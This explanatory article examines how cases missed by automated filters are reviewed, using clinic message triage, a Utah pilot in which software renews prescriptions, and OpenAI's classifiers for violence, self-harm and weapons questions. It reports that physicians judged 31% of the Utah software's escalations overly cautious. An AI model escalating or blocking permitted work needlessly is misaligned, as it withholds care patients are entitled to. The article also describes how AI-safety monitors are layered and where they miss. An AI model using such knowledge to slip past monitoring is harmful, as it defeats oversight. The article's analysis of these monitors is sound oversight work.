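# Who should review the cases an automated filter does not escalate

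## What happens to a case that an automated filter does not escalate?

Many organisations receive more cases than their experts can read. A clinic gets thousands of patient messages, an online platform gets reported posts, and a company that runs an AI system gets conversations that may break its rules. These organisations often use an automated classifier to score each case, and the score determines who, if anyone, reviews it. Escalated cases go to the most qualified reviewers. The rest, usually the large majority, go to less-qualified staff, to another machine or to nobody.

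Sending experts only the cases a filter escalates saves their time for the cases that appear to need it. If the filter escalates a trivial case by mistake, an expert sees it and dismisses it. But if it fails to escalate a serious case (a miss), the case goes to whoever is least likely to notice the mistake.

### From arrival to reviewer

Suppose a clinic uses a filter to screen written messages from patients. The filter turns the text of each message into a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the message resembles the serious ones in the filter's training data. This score can be relied on as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 60% of the cases scored 0.6 are positive, according to *ESR Essentials*, a guide to AI performance measures for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025).

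The filter then compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off that people choose. A message that scores 0.6 counts as serious if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, ran thirteen automated tools on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians had judged each message independently, and 165 were serious. One of the simplest tools, a logistic regression on word frequencies, caught 30% of the serious messages at a threshold that left 80% of the harmless ones unflagged. A lower threshold caught 85.5% of the serious messages but sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician. To catch 97%, the tool had to flag 913 of every 1,000.

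A message above the threshold goes to a qualified reviewer, here a physician. Below it there are several possible destinations. One is a person with less training. Kaiser Permanente's software, for example, sorts messages among teleservice staff, medical assistants, pharmacists and physicians, as Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024) describe in *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*. The person who handles a non-escalated case is its receiving reviewer. If the organisation allows it, the receiving reviewer can re-escalate the case, which means sending it up to a more qualified tier. (A tier is a group of reviewers with the same required qualifications and the same powers to act.)

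A case that the filter does not escalate may also go to a second machine. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* proposes sending urgent complaints, such as sudden changes in vision, to clinicians while automated workflows handle routine queries. Whether a second machine can catch a miss depends on how the designer connects the two. Basu and colleagues tried 156 two-stage combinations in which both tools had to flag a message before it counted as flagged. The logistic regression on its own flagged 160 of the 165 serious messages. When Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, also had to flag a message, the number fell to 48.

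Finally, a case that is not escalated may be reviewed by nobody. In one of the workflows in the same study, the researchers counted how many of the thirteen tools had flagged each message, and proposed no action on messages that at most one tool had flagged. Of these 244 messages, 10 (4.1%) were serious. That is about half the rate in the full set, which is not much reassurance given that at least twelve of the thirteen tools had not flagged them.

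### The error measures, and 10,000 messages

Four terms describe how well a filter performs. Sensitivity is the share of serious cases that the filter escalates. Specificity is the share of non-serious cases that it does not escalate. A false negative is a serious case that scores below the threshold, which in this kind of pipeline is a miss. Negative predictive value is the share of non-escalated cases that are not serious, so 100% minus this value is the miss rate among non-escalated cases.

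As an invented example, suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are serious, and its filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The filter escalates 180 of the serious messages (90%) and does not escalate the other 20. Of the 9,800 messages that are not serious, it correctly leaves 7,840 (80%) unescalated and escalates the other 1,960 by mistake.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
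|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 180 | 1,960 | 2,140 |
| Not escalated | 20 | 7,840 | 7,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The negative predictive value is 7,840 out of 7,860, so the clinic could truthfully advertise that when its filter marks a message as routine, it is right 99.7% of the time. The filter also misses one serious message in ten. Both statements describe the same 20 missed messages, which are about 0.25% of the 7,860 messages that were not escalated and 10% of the 200 serious messages. The 10% figure is the relevant one for a patient who has written in with a real emergency.

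The gap comes from how rare serious messages are. If *p* is the share of cases that are serious, then

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) / [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

With *p* at 2%, the misses contribute only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the denominator, against 0.784 from the harmless messages, so even a bad filter would have a high negative predictive value. If the sensitivity fell to 50%, the filter would miss 100 serious messages instead of 20, but the negative predictive value would fall only from 99.7% to 98.7%. A filter that escalated nothing would still score 98%, because 98% of the messages are harmless, so it makes sense to compare 99.7% with 98% rather than with zero.

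*Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* points out that a test with low sensitivity can have an acceptable negative predictive value when the condition is rare. In an extreme case reported by Basu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, since superseded, caught 3 of the 165 serious messages and had a negative predictive value of 91.8%. Flagging nothing would have given almost the same figure. People still give the measure too much credit. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to reporting on medical AI, describes a negative predictive value of 0.946 as "highly reliable" in an example where the test misses one sick person in five.

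Where serious cases are common, a filter can have a higher sensitivity but a lower negative predictive value. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* compared an app's ratings of walk-in emergency patients with those of professional triage staff. The app caught 93.9% of the urgent patients, a better sensitivity than the invented filter's. But because more than half of the patients were urgent and the app rarely classed anyone as non-urgent, its negative predictive value was only 79.8%. Of the 372 people it classed as non-urgent, 75 were urgent. A negative predictive value from one setting is therefore a poor guide to another where serious cases are more or less common. Klontzas and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside measures that depend on how common the condition is, and calculating the latter for the population that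 will use the tool.

Lowering the threshold enough to eliminate the misses would add to the 1,960 false alarms, and the clinic's physicians already open about twelve escalated messages for every serious one they find. Klontzas and colleagues give a similar example from radiology, a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot, 63% of its alerts would be false. The invented filter is also more accurate than the tools in the Medicaid study, where no tool or combination of tools reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity. A real clinic with similar messages and tools would have to accept more misses, more false alarms or both.

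### Routing is a judgement about competence

A low score is an estimate that a message is probably not serious. Sending the message to a medical assistant also assumes that the assistant knows enough to handle it and to notice if the estimate is wrong. Sensitivity and specificity measure only the filter's accuracy, so they provide no evidence for that assumption.

Emergency nurses regard this kind of sorting as skilled work. *Triage Qualifications and Competency* (Proehl, 2025), a position statement of the US-based Emergency Nurses Association, describes triage as a critical assessment. It calls for a clinician with at least a registered nurse's education and scope of practice (the tasks a licence or role permits) and at least a year of emergency experience. Under the statement, validated AI may support triage but cannot replace a competent clinician's judgement. The statement is not law,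 and a professional association has an obvious interest in taking this position. Even so, a person has to know what major complaints look like to recognise that a complaint is minor.

In primary care, the people who sort messages often have less training than that. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* notes that even when a team shares an inbox, someone must still do the taxing work of judging how urgent each message is. A study by Mitchell Tang of Columbia University and colleagues suggests how fallible that judgement can be. They analysed 3.6 million message threads from a US health system where, in most practices, a nurse or medical assistant reads each message first and decides whether to answer it or pass it on. According to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees them* (2026), the clinician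 whom the patient had addressed replied to 32.0% of threads. The figure was 38.7% when the message opened with the clinician's last name and 25.7% when it had no greeting. It was 49.7% for threads of 200 words or more and 21.0% for messages of 25 words or fewer.

Writing style accounted for 48% of the gap between Black and White patients in reaching the clinician they had written to, while the content of the messages accounted for only 5.7%. Some of the influence of style may be reasonable, since a long message may describe a complicated problem. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that style caused the difference, and it measured who replied, not whether anyone overlooked an emergency. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds* quotes Tang as saying that staff must assess messages quickly,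 and that under those constraints style "may understandably influence" how they prioritise. Automation does not necessarily remove this influence, because a filter trained on past routing decisions can reproduce it.

When a filter wrongly fails to escalate a case, the consequences can be severe. HSSIB's *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a 2024 report by England's health safety investigators, describes a patient with a history of skin cancer who was waiting for a non-urgent dermatology appointment. The patient sent a second online request because the skin problem was getting worse, with signs that suggested a more aggressive cancer. This request did not repeat the medical history, and administrative staff marked it as routine because they assumed the patient was already under follow-up. Two weeks later a GP recognised the danger and made an urgent referral, and the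 patient went on to need complex surgery. Staff sorted this request without a classifier, and the local investigator also pointed to the design of the online tool and how it worked with the patient's other records. But the "routine" label directed the request away from the people who could have spotted the error, and an automated filter's label has the same effect.

### Why the misses stay out of the records

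Suppose the clinic checks its filter using its ordinary records, which list who handled each message and what they concluded. Physicians have read the 2,140 escalated messages and found 180 serious ones, so the clinic can calculate that 8.4% of its escalations were justified. It cannot calculate the filter's sensitivity, because it does not know how many of the 7,860 messages that no physician read were serious.

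If the clinic still estimates the filter's sensitivity from its records, the estimate will be too high. Suppose the receiving reviewers recognise none of the 20 serious messages the filter missed. The records then contain 180 serious messages, all escalated by the filter, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. If better-trained reviewers recognise 15 of the 20 and re-escalate them, the records contain 195 serious messages, of which the filter escalated 180, and its apparent sensitivity drops to 92%. The lower a reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of the filter's misses that the reviewer recognises as serious, the better the filter appears to perform.

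Machine learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the true answer is available only for the cases that an earlier decision selected. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related emergencies from electrocardiograms, connects it to verification bias in diagnostic medicine. Verification bias arises when only selected patients get the definitive test, and researchers have studied it since at least 1983.

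Evidence from elsewhere in health care suggests that many serious misses would go unreported, even when patients get worse. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals whether their own systems had picked up harm events that earlier reviewers had found among hospitalised Medicare patients. Half had not been captured, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. For 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered them to be harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. In England, HSSIB found few recorded serious incidents involving online consultation tools, although staff at the practices it visited could describe examples of harm and acknowledged that they did not always report them. Neither investigation was about automated filters, but there is little reason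 to expect better reporting of a filter's misses, because a medical assistant who sends a routine reply to a message does not see the patient, as hospital staff do.

The remaining way to find misses is to read the non-escalated cases, which is slow. Nearly all cases go unescalated, and very few of those are misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) notes the same problem in checking the labels that AI systems assign to records. At the clinic, one in every 393 non-escalated messages is serious, so a small random sample will probably contain none.

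### What the designer has to specify

Besides choosing a filter and a threshold, the designer has to specify how many review tiers there are, which scores lead to each tier, and what each tier may do. If nobody reviews the clinic's 7,860 non-escalated messages, all 20 misses go uncorrected. If assistants with a catch rate of 50% review them, 10 of the misses can still reach a physician, but only if the assistants are allowed to re-escalate messages as well as reply to them.

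The reviewers' credentials also matter, for the lower tiers as much as for the top one. A promise of "human review" is almost meaningless until it is clear whether the reviewer could recognise a serious message.

The third requirement is an audit, in which someone reviews a sample of the non-escalated cases again. The design should state how the sample is chosen, how large it is and who reviews it. The auditor must be more qualified than the receiving reviewer, because an assistant who recognised none of the 20 serious messages the first time could audit all 7,860 messages and report, in good faith, a miss rate of zero.

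## Which health services already let software decide who sees a patient's request?

Health services that route requests with software have published a good deal about how much work it saves their clinicians, but very little about what it misses. They differ widely in how much they let the software do. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, it sorts written messages for a team of staff to answer. At Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina, it answers the phone. In Utah, it decides whether to renew a patient's prescription, and under an agreement with the state, physicians would eventually check only a small sample of those decisions.

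### Written messages at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser's software labels patients' messages to their physicians by topic, using about 30 labels such as medication requests or respiratory symptoms. Triage nurses and physicians labelled about 20,000 messages to train it, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process*. Messages labelled as urgent go to doctors faster. A regional team tries to resolve each sorted message before it reaches the patient's own physician.

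Liu and colleagues studied 4.7 million messages from April to August 2023. The regional team resolved 31.9% of them, about 1.5 million. Its medical assistants and teleservice representatives resolved 21.4% of all the messages, about a million, while its physicians resolved 7.2% and its pharmacists 3.3%.

"Resolved" here means the message never reached the physician's inbox. A correct answer about pharmacy hours counts as resolved, and so would a polite reply to someone whose breathlessness was the first sign of heart failure. Kaiser Permanente's account doesn't report a miss rate for the messages the team resolved, or how often an assistant passed a message to one of the team's doctors. It reports how often the label for emergent content was applied (7.6%), but not how many emergent messages lacked it. If one in a thousand of the messages closed by assistants and teleservice staff was serious,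 they would have closed about 1,000 serious messages.

Sorting messages by topic can hide an urgent symptom. If a patient asks for a refill and mentions chest pain in the last line, the message may be labeled only as medication, which was the most common label. Fierce Healthcare reports that nearly three in ten messages got two labels. Another 22.4%, more than a million, got none. The researchers named both groups as areas for improvement.

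In Kaiser's favour, assistants who are unsure about a message can ask the pharmacists and doctors on their team. Physicians with overfull inboxes presumably also overlooked urgent messages before the software arrived. But the study measured labelling and workload, so it does not show whether patients are now safer or less safe.

### Phone calls at Duke Cancer Institute

Cancer patients call a triage line to report side effects and to ask about appointments. Duke is extending Sage, an AI voice agent for this line from Ellipsis Health, from a pilot to all eight of its North Carolina locations, according to Hughes (2026) in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. Sage collects details from callers and filters out requests that are not clinical. During the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26%, according to *AI Voice Agents Cut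 Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026), a short commentary by a physician. The agent is projected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year.

About half of all calls therefore changed destination, and Yesil does not say where they went. A nurse may ring back once the agent has taken the details, a scheduler may take over, or the agent may finish the call alone. A nurse who rings back an hour later can still catch something the agent missed. A scheduler might also catch it, but nobody will if the call ends with the agent.

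Yesil gives no miss rate either, and warns that fewer calls to nurses do not mean safer decisions. His example is a low-grade fever, which in a patient on chemotherapy can signal a life-threatening infection. Such a patient might ring with an administrative request, such as moving an infusion, because they feel a bit hot, which may be an emergency. The agent's questions matter as much as its judgement, since many callers will mention a temperature only if asked.

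### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, has given its software more authority than Kaiser or Duke have. The software interviews patients who want to renew a prescription and decides whether to renew it. State and federal laws technically do not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's legislature had set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 that could temporarily suspend rules to let the state test AI products.

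The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* contains the terms. The office, the state's licensing division and the company signed it in October 2025, although the title still says "draft". It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on one.

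The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The drugs it may renew, about 190 in all, include blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription records, and escalates the case if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Otherwise it asks what the drug is for and how well it works, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or escalates the request to a physician. If the software cannot identify the patient or make out the prescription, the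 patient gets an email address for technical support.

The software must escalate when a case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can also refer a renewal to a Doctronic physician, and every renewal they receive is marked as the work of an AI system. Once physicians stop checking renewals in advance, pharmacists become the reviewers who receive everything the software approves. A pharmacist is far better qualified to spot a bad renewal than a teleservice representative is to spot an urgent message, but the agreement does not entitle the pharmacist to see the patient's answers.

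### How the physicians' part shrinks

For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterward, when the patient may already be taking the medicine. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. Doctronic also has a language model check every conversation, but a human gives a second opinion only if the model flags a problem.

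Other accounts of the schedule vary. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, agrees with the contract on the first 250 patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) counts prescriptions instead of patients, in separate batches of 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires checks on all of them. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so 10% could reflect a later change. But in April 2026 the state still described a second phase in which a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after they are issued.

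The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. The state says Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before each step, so officials can hold the pilot back or let it advance with an agreement rate that others would find worrying. 250 patients is also a small number for detecting a rare harm.

### The first five months

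Utah published its first results in May 2026, all from phase one, when a physician checked every renewal before it took effect. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report percentages without the number of patients, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The percentages work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 requests.

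| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal (72%)** | **720** |
| First physician agreed (91% of 720) | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved (3% of 720) | 22 |
| **Software escalated to a physician (28%)** | **280** |
| Physician judged the escalation appropriate (69% of 280) | 193 |
| Physician judged it overly cautious (31% of 280) | 87 |

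When the first physician did not agree with a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the case. At least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of the cases where the software had recommended it.

Unlike the published figures from Kaiser and Duke, these give something close to a miss rate among non-escalated cases. The rate is 9% by the first physician's judgement, or 3% if approval from either of two physicians is enough. A physician could disagree just because they wanted another blood test, so the rate of serious misses is probably well below either number. Doctronic analysed the disagreements with a published scale of medical risk and rated the reported cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*,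 a web page with a status update from about three months into the pilot. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then, partly because a practitioner was authorising every request.

The review may make the software look better than it is. Doctronic's own physicians carried it out, although the state has since started an independent one. A second physician looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the software, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also read the 655 renewals that the first approved, they would presumably have questioned some. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they had little chance of noticing if it had failed to ask about something important.

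The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, also reports that reviewers agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects 100% agreement, but the average doesn't show which cases the disagreements concern. Two physicians may often disagree about whether a cholesterol test is recent enough but never about a patient with signs of internal bleeding. Software could match their overall rate of agreement and still make the wrong decision about the patient with signs of bleeding.

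Early claims for the software were higher. In January a state spokesperson told Axios that, in Doctronic's data, the software's recommendations matched those of human doctors in more than 99% of cases. Doctronic's proposal to the state reports that treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

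Few people objected to the 31% of escalations that physicians found overly cautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, called the results "very reasonable". Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Like moving a filter's threshold, this would remove some of the 87 needless escalations, but probably also some of the 193 justified ones.

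Suppose the software reaches phase three and approves 10,000 renewals with the same error rates. Physicians would have queried between 300 and 900 of them. A physician reviewing a 5–10% sample would see about 15 to 90 of these, generally after the patient had collected the medicine. For the others, the pharmacist would be the last person able to object.

### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members, mostly physicians, wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

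The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the Board to examine the data as it came in. They also reminded the Board that its role is advisory and complained in a footnote that it may issue such letters only through public meetings.

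The two sides were partly arguing about different phases. The state's reply is a good defence of phase one, in which the software proposes and a physician decides. The Board's objection is strongest against phase three, when no physician would look at 90% or more of the renewals. For that phase, officials offered random sampling and promised that the software would first have to be shown to be safe.

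The American College of Physicians (2026), a professional body for internal medicine with 163,000 members, made the same point in a June letter to the Board, writing that agreement between the software and its reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe to work alone. The College said evaluators should also check whether the software misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors or wrongly refuses refills. It urged the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe.

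It also raised the problem of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too much. In Utah, that could distort the evaluation as well as the care, because a physician who defers to the software raises the agreement rate. Physicians have an obvious professional interest in keeping this work, as the emergency nurses had in triage, but the question about missed problems is still a good one, and agreement rates do not measure those problems.

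### What a refill normally involves

The best argument for the pilot is that ordinary refills get less attention than the Board's letter implies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician approves requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The memo also cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. If they can't use the software, some of them may go without their medicine.

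The office conceded that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's software has only the patient's answers and a record of dispensed drugs. These may not show that the patient's kidney function has declined, that a hospital recently stopped the drug, or that someone on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. A physician reviewing the renewal with the same information would not learn of these changes either. According to the memo, this kind of history matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

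Even so, the office decided against requiring access to health records, because that would exclude many patients who have no regular provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note why when they decline.

It was stricter about particular drugs and proposed removing flecainide, a treatment for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding, interacting medicines and recent or planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. This fixed rule is crude and will escalate some people with a harmless bruise. But it doesn't depend on the software's overall assessment, so it still works when that assessment is wrong, as long as the patient answers truthfully.

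The office also wanted current laboratory values on file before any renewal of these three drugs. This is hard to reconcile with its statement earlier in the same memo that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. That exclusion was one of its reasons for not insisting on full health records.

The office also proposed removing the malpractice waiver from Doctronic's terms of service and exempting renewals from the cap on damages. The terms said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had already criticised the contract as unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reports. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at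 the start. Tuning the software to escalate fewer cases could be such a change.

Some of this has changed the pilot. The State of Utah's slides list the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms and outside validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements.

### Developments since August 2026

The pilot was still in phase one in about August, seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had formed a joint working group with the Board. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, vetting a new proposal now involves that group, after a review by independent clinicians. This addresses the Board's complaint that it found out too late, at least for future pilots.

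There may be many of those, since the slides include a request for the Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. In October the state made it possible for an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has already chosen the drug for that patient. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots from three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

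Under Doctronic's agreement, the rate at which pharmacists send renewals back to a physician first becomes a benchmark in phase two. Phase one therefore tests the software and the company's physicians, but not the pharmacists most patients would rely on in phase three.

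## Who reviews what the classifiers of AI developers and online platforms flag, and who sees the rest?

A patient who writes to a clinic expects someone to read the message and can write again if nobody replies. Chatbot users do not expect a reply from the company that runs the chatbot, and may never know that a classifier scored their conversation. So if the classifier fails to flag a conversation that needed review, the mistake can go unnoticed until someone gets hurt.

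AI developers and platforms usually say that a case is "flagged". A flag is weaker than an escalation because it normally sends the case to trained staff, who decide whether anyone more expert should see it.

### Conversations about violence

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning an attack. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools scan what people write and how they behave. "Trained personnel" then read each flagged conversation in context. They can ban the account, dismiss the case as low risk, or send it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

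An expert therefore sees a conversation only if a machine and then a first tier of staff have both picked it out. OpenAI says it trains these staff on its policies and protocols, and in an August 2025 post it described them as "a small team trained on our usage policies" with the power to ban accounts. In a job advert reposted on a recruitment site, OpenAI sought experienced trust-and-safety staff who could investigate complex cases. None of this training or experience is a clinical or forensic qualification. Judging whether a user intends to kill someone takes a different skill from judging whether a conversation breaks the usage policies.

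Users can appeal a ban, which lets OpenAI discover some of its false alarms. It has no similar way to discover misses, because a user whose plans went unnoticed will not complain. Other people can report a conversation, and OpenAI says that automated systems and "a trained team of experts" review such reports. But people can report only what they have seen, and ChatGPT conversations, unlike public posts, stay private unless the user shares them.

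OpenAI's April 2026 statement mentions no check on the conversations that its systems leave unflagged.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

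In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the user's account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because the reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for referral.

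The classifier flagged the case, but it went no further than the people who received it. The case would have looked like a success in OpenAI's records, much like Kaiser Permanente's "resolved" messages, because staff had found a violation and acted on it.

Better-qualified reviewers might have called the police, but O'Leary's letter suggests that the rule the reviewers were applying mattered at least as much. Users may never mention a target, a method and a date, and OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible to allow for this. She wrote that it would refer the same account under the new criteria. She also wrote that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help with difficult cases, and that OpenAI had brought in such experts to refine its criteria "several months" earlier, so they were probably not involved in June 2025. An expert bound by the old criteria could still have reached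 the same decision, so a designer has to choose both the reviewers and their instructions well.

The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the system missed this account. The company discovered it only after the mass shooting, when the attacker's name became public.

O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. That reassessment depends on someone reading conversations that score below the current threshold. Staff who read only flagged conversations can learn that the threshold is too low, but not that it is too high.

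The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that it failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company tries to balance privacy with public safety and to avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals (CGTN, 2026). This defence of a high bar for referrals deserves some weight, because a lower bar could lead armed officers to question a novelist who was only researching a murder scene.

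OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or more than two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many conversations staff reviewed and how many of the referrals turned out to be justified.

### Self-harm, and problems nobody was looking for

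Far more users talk about harming themselves. In any given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI figures in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so about 1.2 million people expressed suicidal intent each week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person, OpenAI would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers for this category alone.

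OpenAI relies mostly on ChatGPT itself to respond to users at risk of self-harm. The chatbot shows crisis resources, encourages people to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. For teenagers with linked parental accounts, OpenAI may notify a parent if its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. In an August 2025 post, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

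Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. A flag is of limited use if nobody reviews the conversation in time.

According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a Khaleej Times reprint of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI's investigators for a period searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

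Lowering a threshold would not have fixed this, because no classifier was scoring conversations for distress. Studying the accuracy of the existing classifiers could not have revealed the problem either, because even a perfect fraud detector would not flag a suicidal user. Someone reading a few hundred ordinary conversations each week might have noticed, if they were free to report problems that were not on the list.

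Having people read a small sample of ordinary conversations for safety raises a serious privacy objection. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. A company that accepts this intrusion to improve its product can't easily argue that reading a small sample for safety would be unacceptable.

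The law requires OpenAI to report child sexual abuse material, and software can match uploaded images against lists of known ones. Neither is true of a vague threat in a long conversation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The count shows that the detection system is active, but not how many unfamiliar images matched nothing.

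### Classifiers in sequence

Developers often use two classifiers to screen questions that might help someone make a biological weapon, running one that needs little compute before one that needs more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety document published with the model in August 2025, describes a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model judges whether the answer would be dangerous, and the system can withhold it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, describes a similar sequence for cybersecurity. Anthropic has also run real-time classifiers against biological and other weapons misuse since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

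Blocking an answer immediately has an advantage over the pipelines described so far, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer acting in time. Human reviewers get involved later, mainly to decide what to do about the account.

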